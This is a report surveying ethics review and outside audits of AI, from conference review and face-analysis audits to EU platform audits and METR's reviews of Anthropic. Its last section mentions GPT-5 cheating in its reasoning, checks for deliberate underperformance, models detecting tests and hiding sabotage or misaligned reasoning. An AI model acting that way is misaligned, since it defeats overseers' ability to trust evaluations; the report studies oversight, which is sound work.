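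Researchers from 23 of the 35 small projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. Even if the review changed nothing in the other twelve projects, that is more than a third of all 35. The interviews were less encouraging, with only four of 16 researchers able to name a concrete change. Two of those changes were significant. One team was thinking of making privacy its main research question. Six other researchers expected the review to influence their work later but could not yet say how.

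The panel raised new risks that the researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects, which is a good argument for having a second reader. The evidence that the review changed the research is weaker, because it depends on what researchers said about themselves and nobody had asked about their habits before the review. A few had also applied partly because they liked the idea of the review.

### Impact statements at NeurIPS

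In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its possible effects on society, good and bad.

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. For about 10% of papers, and 25% of theoretical ones, the authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable". The conference had allowed this for very theoretical work. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail. By a crude count of synonyms, authors used words for "positive" more often than words for "negative".

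Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) closely read 300 of the statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Authors mentioned efficiency in 30% of them, bias in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on employment in 6%. They often presented efficiency as a technical merit without explaining what it would mean for anybody outside the field. Some wrote that their work had no negative effects. Others added a brief caveat at the end, such as that any method of this type could have military uses. Authors suggested who should address the harms in only 24% of the statements.

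Many statements were thin, partly because NeurIPS announced the requirement when much of the research was already well advanced, and set no standard of quality. Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey in which most authors had spent less than two hours on theirs. Researchers also had little practice, because funders' application forms tend to ask about public benefit, as *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) points out. Still, even a short paragraph was an improvement, since an earlier study cited by Nanayakkara and colleagues found that influential machine-learning papers almost never discussed harms to society.

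NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, after authors had asked for clearer guidance and more freedom over where to discuss these matters. The checklist asked, among other things, whether the paper discussed negative effects. This discussion now counted towards the page limit, so a longer one left less room for results.

### Ethics reviewers at conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS also piloted a process that let its technical reviewers flag papers for a separate group of ethics reviewers, and it expanded the process the next year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, by Bengio, Raji and colleagues who helped to run it, describes the aim as "educational, not prohibitive". Technical reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that the authors dealt with the problems, and all eight eventually got in. They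 rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds, because the authors could not realistically have made the changes needed before the final deadline.

The flags were not very consistent. As part of a wider experiment, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees. One committee flagged 23 of them and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. If the committees had flagged papers at random, the expected overlap would have been

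23 × 22 / 882 ≈ 0.6

so the flags did contain some information. But when one committee flagged a paper, there was only about a 13% chance that the other did too. An author with a real problem could easily get through by luck.

*Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results for the next year. Of 419 flagged papers in the main track, 103 had no apparent ethical issue. Technical reviewers also missed papers with clear problems, which the organisers found by searching for terms such as "facial recognition".

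Reviewers found it easier to confirm problems with data. In the track for datasets and benchmarks, 31 of the 81 flagged papers had confirmed issues, often involving consent or privacy, and the ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for four. NAACL, a conference on language technology, accepted seven papers conditionally in 2021, mostly asking authors to clarify how they had handled research on people, according to NAACL's *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process*. At Stanford, 14 of the 35 applicants for small grants wrote about risks that were the ordinary ethics board's responsibility. Much of the review meant to protect society therefore dealt with the older problem of protecting research participants, probably because a missing consent form is much easier to identify than a harm that may happen years later.

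The share of papers flagged at NeurIPS fell from 4.37% to 3.77% in 2023. NeurIPS interpreted this as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. That may be true, but main-track reviewers also had to name a specific area of concern that year, which would have discouraged careless flags.

### What authors did after a flag

The best evidence on whether conference review changes research comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, September 2026). They studied ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, because it publishes all submissions and their reviews, including those it rejects. Of the 2,498 papers they found with ethics flags, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to later public versions and compared those versions with the submissions.

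In 217 cases (49%), the authors made no visible change related to the concern. In another 153 (34%), they mainly changed the wording, for example by softening a claim or adding a paragraph about limitations. In the remaining 76 (17%), they changed their methods or procedures, such as removing information that identified people, adding a safety test or getting approval from an ethics board.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made partial concessions while the reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Only three of the 25 authors invited to an interview agreed, and one of them said peer review was "mostly to filter out papers".

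The 17% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the flags were justified. If a quarter were mistaken, as in the main track of NeurIPS in 2022, and all the changes were made in response to justified flags, the figure would rise to about 23%. The 17% would also be too low if some authors had abandoned a harmful project after a flag, because the study could not trace those cases. But some of the 76 might have made the same changes anyway. None of these corrections seems likely to raise the figure above half.

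Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they submit a paper to another conference. At present, a rejected author can resubmit to reviewers who don't know about the problem. They also propose an ethics review before the full paper, while authors can still change how they collect data or run experiments.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, but at first released only the smallest of its four versions. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation in emails and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

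Four outside institutions studied the model during those nine months. Researchers at Cornell University picked fake news articles from the model's better attempts and showed them to readers. Readers found articles from the second-smallest version credible about 66% of the time and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, similar to the figure for real *New York Times* articles. In a later test without hand-picking, the increase in size to the largest version made less difference than the previous increase. This result was useful for deciding on a release because it suggested that the largest version would add little danger once the second-largest was public.

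A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing and found that its output quickly came to reflect the ideology. The training also made the model's text harder for an existing detector to recognise. The University of Texas at Austin also studied detection, and the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias.

OpenAI built its own detector, which was about 95% accurate on an equal mix of human and machine text, but its flags would be less reliable where machine text is rare. If only one post in 100 came from a machine, and the detector misclassified human and machine text at the same rate, humans would have written about five in six of the posts it flagged.

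OpenAI also watched online forums for signs that people were misusing GPT-2. It found some discussion of misuse, mostly soon after the announcement and among people with little technical skill, but almost no sign that anyone had acted on it. The delayed release may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Solaiman and colleagues admit that they would probably have missed what governments or skilled criminals were doing. Students at Brown University published a similar model in August, and OpenAI still reported no significant misuse in November, so the last few months of delay probably prevented little misuse.

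The delay gave researchers time to study the model before everyone had it, but OpenAI controlled this work. Its standard agreement required partners to get written approval before publishing, though OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that testers don't have to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

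Staged release also depends on keeping the model secure. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Timing and the power to withhold

| Case | When the review took place | What the reviewer could withhold | Reasoning it produced |
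|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford grants | Before funding | Money, subject to the funder's final say | Specific questions, and new risks in most small projects |
| NeurIPS impact statements | Near the end of the research | Almost nothing | Mostly short and often general, with a few thorough exceptions |
| Conference ethics reviewers | After the research | Publication, but only rarely | Expert comments, on an inconsistent choice of papers |
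| GPT-2 | After training, before full release | The model, but the developer was its own reviewer | Experiments on credibility, misuse and detection |

Most of this evidence is about what researchers wrote or reported, not whether harm was avoided. Nishi and colleagues came closer by checking whether methods had changed, but a better method may not have prevented any harm. OpenAI looked for harm but could not know what would have happened without the delay.

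The cases also differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature. Stanford's review, for example, was both early and tied to funding. Still, timing seems to matter. The paper that NeurIPS rejected needed changes that its authors no longer had time to make, and one Stanford researcher could not act on the panel's advice because the data had already been collected.

Reviewers' power over researchers also matters. Among the Stanford researchers whose proposals the panel had passed without asking for a response, 37% said they would go through the review again only if they had to, so a voluntary scheme would have lost them. Many of the ICLR authors' concessions disappeared once the reviewers could no longer affect the result, which shows the limits of temporary power.

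Ethics review is harder to apply to a company racing to release a product than in any of these cases. A Stanford professor who waits a few weeks for a grant loses little, and somebody else controls the money. OpenAI had no sales to lose by delaying GPT-2, which it was giving away. A frontier developer controls its own budget and has already paid to train a model by the time it comes up for release. Review could happen earlier if a panel had to examine the plan for each large training run before the run received computing power. Bernstein and colleagues suggest something similar for companies, with permission to hire staff depending on review.

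Carrying flags forward would transfer more easily. A rule could require a developer to tell each new auditor about the previous auditor's unresolved findings, including those about earlier versions of the model. Without such a rule, the developer could wait for an auditor who doesn't know about the problem, as the ICLR authors did with reviewers.

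## Evidence from audits of algorithms already in use

Auditors of a system already in use can measure what it does, publish the result and return later to see whether the company has changed anything, whereas ethics reviewers have to guess at harms before they happen. Researchers and regulators have audited software that analyses faces, screens job applicants and selects what people see online.

### Face analysis and the effect of being named

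In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that classify a person's sex from a photograph. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, so that the set included many dark-skinned and light-skinned faces. They then ran each product on the portraits and counted the mistakes.

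Overall accuracy ranged from 88% to 94%, which hid a large difference between groups. All three products misclassified more than 20% of the darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men.

In August 2018, about six months after the first audit's results came out, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test. They added two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and reported the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019).

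| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

The set included 271 darker-skinned women, so Microsoft's mistakes on this group fell from about 56 to about four, far too large a drop to be luck. All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions of their products by then.

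This is some of the best evidence that publicity alone can work. The researchers had no legal power over the companies, no contract with them and no access beyond what any customer could buy. They also measured the products directly, before and after, whereas most studies of ethics review relied on what researchers wrote or said about their own work.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos earlier, which weakens the comparison with them, because they might have been improving just as fast from a worse starting point. The researchers also didn't choose the first three companies at random, and any of them might have been planning an update anyway.

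Amazon publicly disputed the follow-up audit, but *Saving Face* (2020) reports that the company released an updated product after the results came out, as Microsoft had done. In a later test of several face-analysis tasks, both companies' products had their smallest gaps between groups in guessing sex, the task on which auditors had publicly embarrassed them. This makes it less likely that the timing of the updates was a coincidence.

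That result also suggests that the effect may be narrow. *Saving Face* warns that companies may fix only the task and the groups that an audit covers. A company that wants to look good in the next audit has little reason to check its other products for similar faults.

Error rates also don't measure how customers use the software, and a more accurate product may make police surveillance more effective. In June 2020, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon paused police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to US police without a federal law. The audits had given campaigners good evidence, but the companies acted during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, two years after *Gender Shades*.

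Publicity has sometimes led a company to drop a system instead of repairing it. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter stopped using its image-cropping software for most previews after outside researchers and its own staff confirmed the racial bias that users had noticed.

### New York's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires a yearly independent audit of certain automated tools that employers use to screen job applicants or assess employees for promotion. Employers must also post a summary of the results on their website and tell candidates about the tool.

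The auditor compares how the tool treats people of each sex and race:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies generally regard a lower ratio as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although it might well face a lawsuit under another one. The city was relying on the risk of lawsuits and on applicants avoiding employers with bad results.

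#### How many employers posted audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues recruited 155 students to search the websites of 391 employers in autumn 2023, for up to 30 minutes each, as a keen job applicant might. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). Of the 267 employers with openings in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report.

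Nobody can tell whether 95% of employers were breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two companies could buy identical software and have different duties if one says the score counts most and the other says it counts as much as the interview. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

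When an audit is missing, regulators and applicants can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance." One employer said it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York but still used them elsewhere. That is a real change in conduct, but it doesn't prove that the employer's hiring became fairer.

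The study looked only at companies likely to hire Cornell University graduates, a few months after enforcement began. But Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Auditing the Audits*, after spending hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to November 2024. They found 116 audits, from just 31 employers and software vendors. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

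Employers also have a good reason not to publish a bad result. The maximum fine of $1,500 a day comes to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more, and a published audit might help the plaintiff win. Wright and colleagues cite interviews in which auditors said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in their own collection were below 0.8, although auditors had said many tools on the market fail the four-fifths rule.

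The later collection complicates this explanation, because Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The two figures are closer than they seem, since each audit contains many ratios, but many employers evidently did publish unflattering results. The numbers are probably low partly because employers hide bad results, but more because they decide that the law doesn't apply to them.

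#### What the audits measured

Even the published audits often reveal little about how an employer's tool treats real applicants. In 16% of the reports, the auditor used test data instead of actual hiring records. Some of these auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores could not show whether the tool was biased. Other auditors pooled data from several employers, so a company could post an audit that included few or none of its own applicants.

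Missing data caused more trouble. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50% of men and 45 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.9, and that another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for women would be

45 / (100 + 50) = 30%

and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool accepted all 50, the rate would be 95/150, or about 63%, and women would be doing better than men.

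Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, which unrealistically assigns every applicant of unknown race or sex to whichever group is being checked, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. If those applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, 28% could have been below 0.8. Yet one auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked race or sex data for the vast majority of applicants.

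#### Enforcement

In a December 2025 audit covering the first two years of New York City's AI hiring law, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's consumer department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, although it was supposed to.

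The department relied on complaints to find violations, but the city's telephone hotline misdirected 75% of test calls made by the Comptroller's staff. Applicants would have struggled to complain anyway, because they seldom know that software has rejected them.

These figures give a rough idea of how little an employer had to fear. If the department spotted one problem in 17, and always imposed the maximum fine for a full year, the expected fine for an employer with a problem would be

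$547,500 / 17 ≈ $32,000

Even this assumes that someone at the department looks at the employer's audit. In mid-2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action by the city. The department has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools, which would help it check whether an employer has wrongly decided that the law doesn't apply.

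### Yearly audits of platforms in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a law on online services, leaves companies much less room to decide whether the audit rules cover them. The European Commission designates platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company meets dozens of duties, from giving users a point of contact to assessing "systemic risks" such as harm to elections or children.

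For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) quotes the requirement that auditors recommend specific measures, with a timetable, whenever the opinion is not positive. The company must then publish a response, as Google did after its second audit. A company can reject a recommendation if it explains why.

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reports that three of the Big Four accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of them.

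#### What the auditors concluded

A service can receive a negative overall opinion in a Digital Services Act audit after passing nearly every individual duty. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) shows that 84% of services received a negative overall opinion in the first round, and 19 of 23 did in the second. Of the conclusions auditors reached on individual duties, 11% were negative in the first round and 6% in the second.

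Those percentages leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) shows that nine of the 19 services had more than one such duty in the first round. The main reason was that the Commission had opened its own investigation. Auditors argued that they could not form an opinion because the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen.

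In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 duties, including the central ones on systemic risk. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) finds nothing in the law that allows this. Holznagel's objection is persuasive, because an auditor can always state an opinion based on the evidence it has. Another body might always know more, so if that were a good reason to withhold a conclusion, auditors could seldom give one on the most important duties.

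#### Whose criteria they used

Many duties in the DSA depend on vague words, such as "promptly" or "frequently", that someone has to interpret. Holznagel found that in its audit of Facebook, EY copied the text of the law as its criterion and added the company's own definition where one existed. Under their contract, EY would not give opinions on how to interpret the law.

Facebook has to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. It defined "frequently" as seven violations in a year, after which it blocks the user's access in the relevant place for 24 hours. EY checked Facebook against definitions like this one without asking whether they were strict enough. But the definitions are now public, and a regulator can challenge them.

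A company could also satisfy the wording of a rule while making it useless. Large platforms must offer a feed that does not depend on profiling the user. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version didn't stay switched on, but its auditor, EY, raised no objection. An auditor could have checked this with an ordinary phone and account.

The auditors were particularly cautious about algorithms. In its audit of YouTube, EY expressed no opinion on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of the algorithmic systems, and KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in other reports. Holznagel calls this a white flag, since recommendation systems create many of the risks the law is meant to reduce.

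*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examines the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and finds inconsistent methods with little technical depth. It traces this to auditing standards designed for financial accounts and office computer systems, where a procedure that works today will probably work tomorrow. A recommendation system, however, responds to each user and keeps changing.

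They would have auditors create simulated users and record what the platform shows them. For example, an auditor could set up accounts that pose as teenagers with different interests and see whether the advertisements match those interests. Tests like this can also expose false explanations that an auditor would miss by reading only the company's documentation. They cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

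KPMG gives a more favourable account. It classifies nearly 80% of the first-round work as direct testing, either alone or combined with checks on the company's controls. But direct testing can mean as little as inspecting one confirmation message, and KPMG is one of the main firms in the industry it was assessing.

#### How X replaced a critical auditor

FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), gave opinions even on matters the Commission was investigating. It was the only auditor in that round to issue negative opinions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk. It found that X had not properly considered how its recommendations, advertising and content moderation contributed to those risks.

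X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was still investigating and might reach a different view. For the next audit it hired another firm, BDO, which withheld its opinion wherever an investigation was open. According to KPMG's second analysis, every opinion X received on an individual duty in that round was positive or positive with comments.

A company may change auditors, and regular rotation can protect independence. But Albert points out that only X and AliExpress changed auditors between the two rounds, and that BDO belongs to an industry group that advises auditors to withhold opinions in these cases. X could therefore predict that BDO's report would give fewer opinions. Random assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would have prevented X from choosing an auditor whose report it could predict.

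#### Whether the second round was better

The share of negative opinions on manipulative design fell from about 26% to 5%, and negative opinions on recommendation systems disappeared. But the share rose from 15% to 43% for platforms' duty to promptly tell people who report content what they decided and how to appeal.

The results may have improved because platforms changed their conduct, because they learned to document it better, or because auditors became more lenient. The second round also included four new services. The improvement on recommendation systems is especially hard to interpret, because auditors said in the first round that they were giving no opinion on how those systems work.

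Other comparisons of the reports are discouraging. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors at eight platforms assessed compliance with a rule on influencer marketing. All eight platforms passed, even though their auditors understood the rule differently and tested it with varying rigour. The campaign group Liberties compared two sets of the platforms' own risk assessments and found no meaningful change in how they dealt with threats to elections and public debate. Zornetta's *Beyond Self-Reporting* (2026) reviewed all 19 first-round audits and found significant problems in how auditors verified the platforms' transparency data, one of the more factual parts of their job.

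The Commission issued its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, charging X €120 million for breaching transparency rules. The fine was based on the Commission's own investigation, which had begun before any DSA audit existed. Albert concludes that the audits currently add very little on systemic risk, though they give some view of how platforms try to comply. That seems right so far, but there have been only two rounds of audits, and the Commission could fix several of the faults by telling auditors what it expects.

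### Facebook's civil rights audit

Facebook had more freedom over its civil rights audit because no law required it to publish anything or respond. It hired Laura Murphy, a former executive of the American Civil Liberties Union. The final report covered elections, hate speech, advertising, algorithmic bias and privacy. WHYY's *Facebook civil rights audit* quotes the report's description of a "seesaw of progress and setbacks".

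Facebook adopted several measures during and just after the audit. It banned interference with the 2020 census, promised to appoint a senior executive for civil rights, and filled the post in January 2021. It also banned praise of white nationalism. The auditors urged it to extend this ban to posts that promote the ideology without naming it, but it had not done so. It stopped advertisers from using age, sex or postcode to target housing, job and credit advertisements in the United States. That was probably the most significant change, but Facebook had agreed to it in a legal settlement with civil rights groups, so the audit was only partly responsible.

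Facebook resisted the auditors' recommendations on political speech. The auditors wanted stricter enforcement of its rules against voter suppression and objected to its exemption of politicians from fact-checking. Murphy said the exemption "elevates the speech of people who are already powerful". Facebook kept the exemption, although more than 900 companies had joined an advertising boycott over hate speech by the time the report came out. The Los Angeles Times' *Audit finds Facebook decisions have caused serious setbacks* (2020) reports that civil rights leaders who met Mark Zuckerberg that week doubted he would carry out the recommendations, because the company had overlooked earlier ones.

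### Why some audits changed conduct

Legal force doesn't explain which audits worked. Buolamwini and Gebru's audit had none, yet the companies they named cut their error rates within months. New York City can fine employers for each day they violate its audit law, and the European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act, but there is little sign that the audits under either law have changed much.

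One difference is that anybody could repeat the *Gender Shades* test. It reported an error rate for each named company, and Microsoft could not have lowered its rate by rewriting a policy document. When an audit finds that a platform's risk assessment needs "clearer documentation", the platform can easily comply by revising the document, and outsiders cannot check whether users are any safer.

The face-analysis companies also could not avoid the audit or replace the auditor, whereas employers in New York could decide that the law didn't cover them, and X could hire another firm. Avoiding coverage should be harder for frontier developers, because there are few of them and the legal thresholds are numerical. A well-known developer, for instance, would struggle to ignore Illinois's yearly audit requirement without being noticed. But developers could still easily replace a strict auditor wherever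 they choose their own.

The effect of publicity also depends on how much a company would lose by fixing the fault. A company could fix a face classifier by training it on more varied photographs, and the better product would also sell better. Facebook's rules on politicians were part of its business and its public position, so the same embarrassment achieved less. In New York, employers had a reason not to publish, since a bad audit could hurt an employer more than publishing none. Auditors should therefore expect publicity to work best on faults that are cheap to fix and embarrassing to keep. Fixing other faults requires someone who has the power to compel changes and uses it.

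Even after a successful audit, a company may have learned only to pass that particular test. Auditors can make this harder by adding new photographs, tasks and groups of people in later audits, while keeping part of the old test to measure progress.

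## What outside reviews of frontier developers have found

People who review frontier developers usually need the company's permission, because the evidence they want concerns unreleased models and internal practices. The researchers who embarrassed the makers of face-analysis software could buy access like any other customer. A few organisations do most of the reviews of frontier developers, and their terms vary widely.

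### Who reviews, and on what terms

METR has one of the longest public records among outside reviewers. According to its website, it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. These companies have also given it model access and free tokens, the units by which developers charge for model use. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Apollo Research, SecureBio and government institutes in Britain and the United States also test some models by agreement with the developers.

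The Frontier Model Forum says few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. It adds that without technical standards, assessors design their studies differently, which makes the results hard to compare.

Early reviewers had little power. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asks people not to say that it "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It had worked under confidentiality agreements, had no right to tell outsiders what it found, and had too little access for a proper evaluation. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release.

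By August 2025, when METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI was answering questions as well as supplying a model. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. An AI reviewer also read GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. Its results helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. Lucas Sato of METR later listed what had been cut from the public report, including details of the checklist and some longer extracts of reasoning, and said that none of the cuts affected the conclusions. But readers could not see the full checklist, so they had to take part of METR's reassurance on trust.

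Terms also differ between reviews of the same company. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access to Claude Opus 5.5 for a pre-release test in September 2026. It received no payment, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from an internal company document. Anthropic could have vetoed their review, but the review was published without redactions. A veto matters even if the company never seems to use it, because readers would probably not hear about a blocked review.

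The agreement Anthropic announced in October gives METR a stronger position. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes the terms. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may describe the redactions publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

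### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its published risk reports, Anthropic argues, with evidence, that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot written as practice for obligations the company might later have under its safety framework. It concluded, and METR agreed, that the risk from Anthropic's models acting on their own against human wishes was very low but not fully negligible.

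METR (2026) was more critical of the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, although it accepted the conclusion. It read the unredacted text and other internal material. It thought the company's alignment tests might have missed problems because the model could detect that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had not caught, which suggested there might be more. It found several supporting claims weak without further analysis, and recommended deeper study of evaluation awareness and disguised misaligned reasoning.

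METR added that it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence, but a reviewer advising on whether to release a model won't have it, and so will be less certain than METR was. Weeks without an incident also do little to rule out sabotage that a model has managed to hide.

Anthropic revised its report in response to the review and sent METR the new version on 3 March. METR expected the public version to include similar changes. The model was already on sale, so the review could not have influenced its release.

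In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim. The reviewers said they had seen non-public material from Anthropic, including some it had shared for an earlier review. This second version of the review takes account of changes that Anthropic planned to make, and it keeps the same verdict.

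METR judged the argument, and an unsupported conclusion may still be true. But a developer that relies on a weak argument when its models are fairly safe may rely on a similar one when they aren't. The Frontier Model Forum calls this sort of work a holistic review. It warns that documents describe how a system is meant to work, so a reviewer who reads them without running tests can miss how it behaves under stress.

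### How fast Anthropic's research is speeding up

In the most thorough of its published reviews, METR examined how much AI is accelerating AI research at Anthropic. If models do much of the work of building their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive faster than safety staff can prepare for them. Anthropic therefore has an early-warning threshold for models that greatly speed up its research.

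In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into its main software (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). According to the public version of the report, AI had sped up the company's research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR was allowed to read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below a factor of two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

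Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two, but it left out the company's own doubt about the point on which its early warning might depend. METR found the omission because it could read both versions. Testing the model from outside would not have revealed it.

METR then made its own estimate. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, doing the work of about two and a half full-time people. They held around fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They took no payment beyond free tokens, which they used mostly to analyse the data.

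METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement used an index that combines many test scores into one number. Since October 2025, this index had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

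The estimate depends heavily on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offers two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to tests than competitors' models.

METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate of progress has doubled, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then AI by itself would have raised the rate to

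1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old one. That is close to Anthropic's private estimate, though METR calls its 80% figure substantially uncertain.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) applied these findings to the August report. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who went further and wrote that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked already crossed. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes them less likely to have been looking for an alarming result.

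#### The missing evidence

METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk, so the public cannot check that evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

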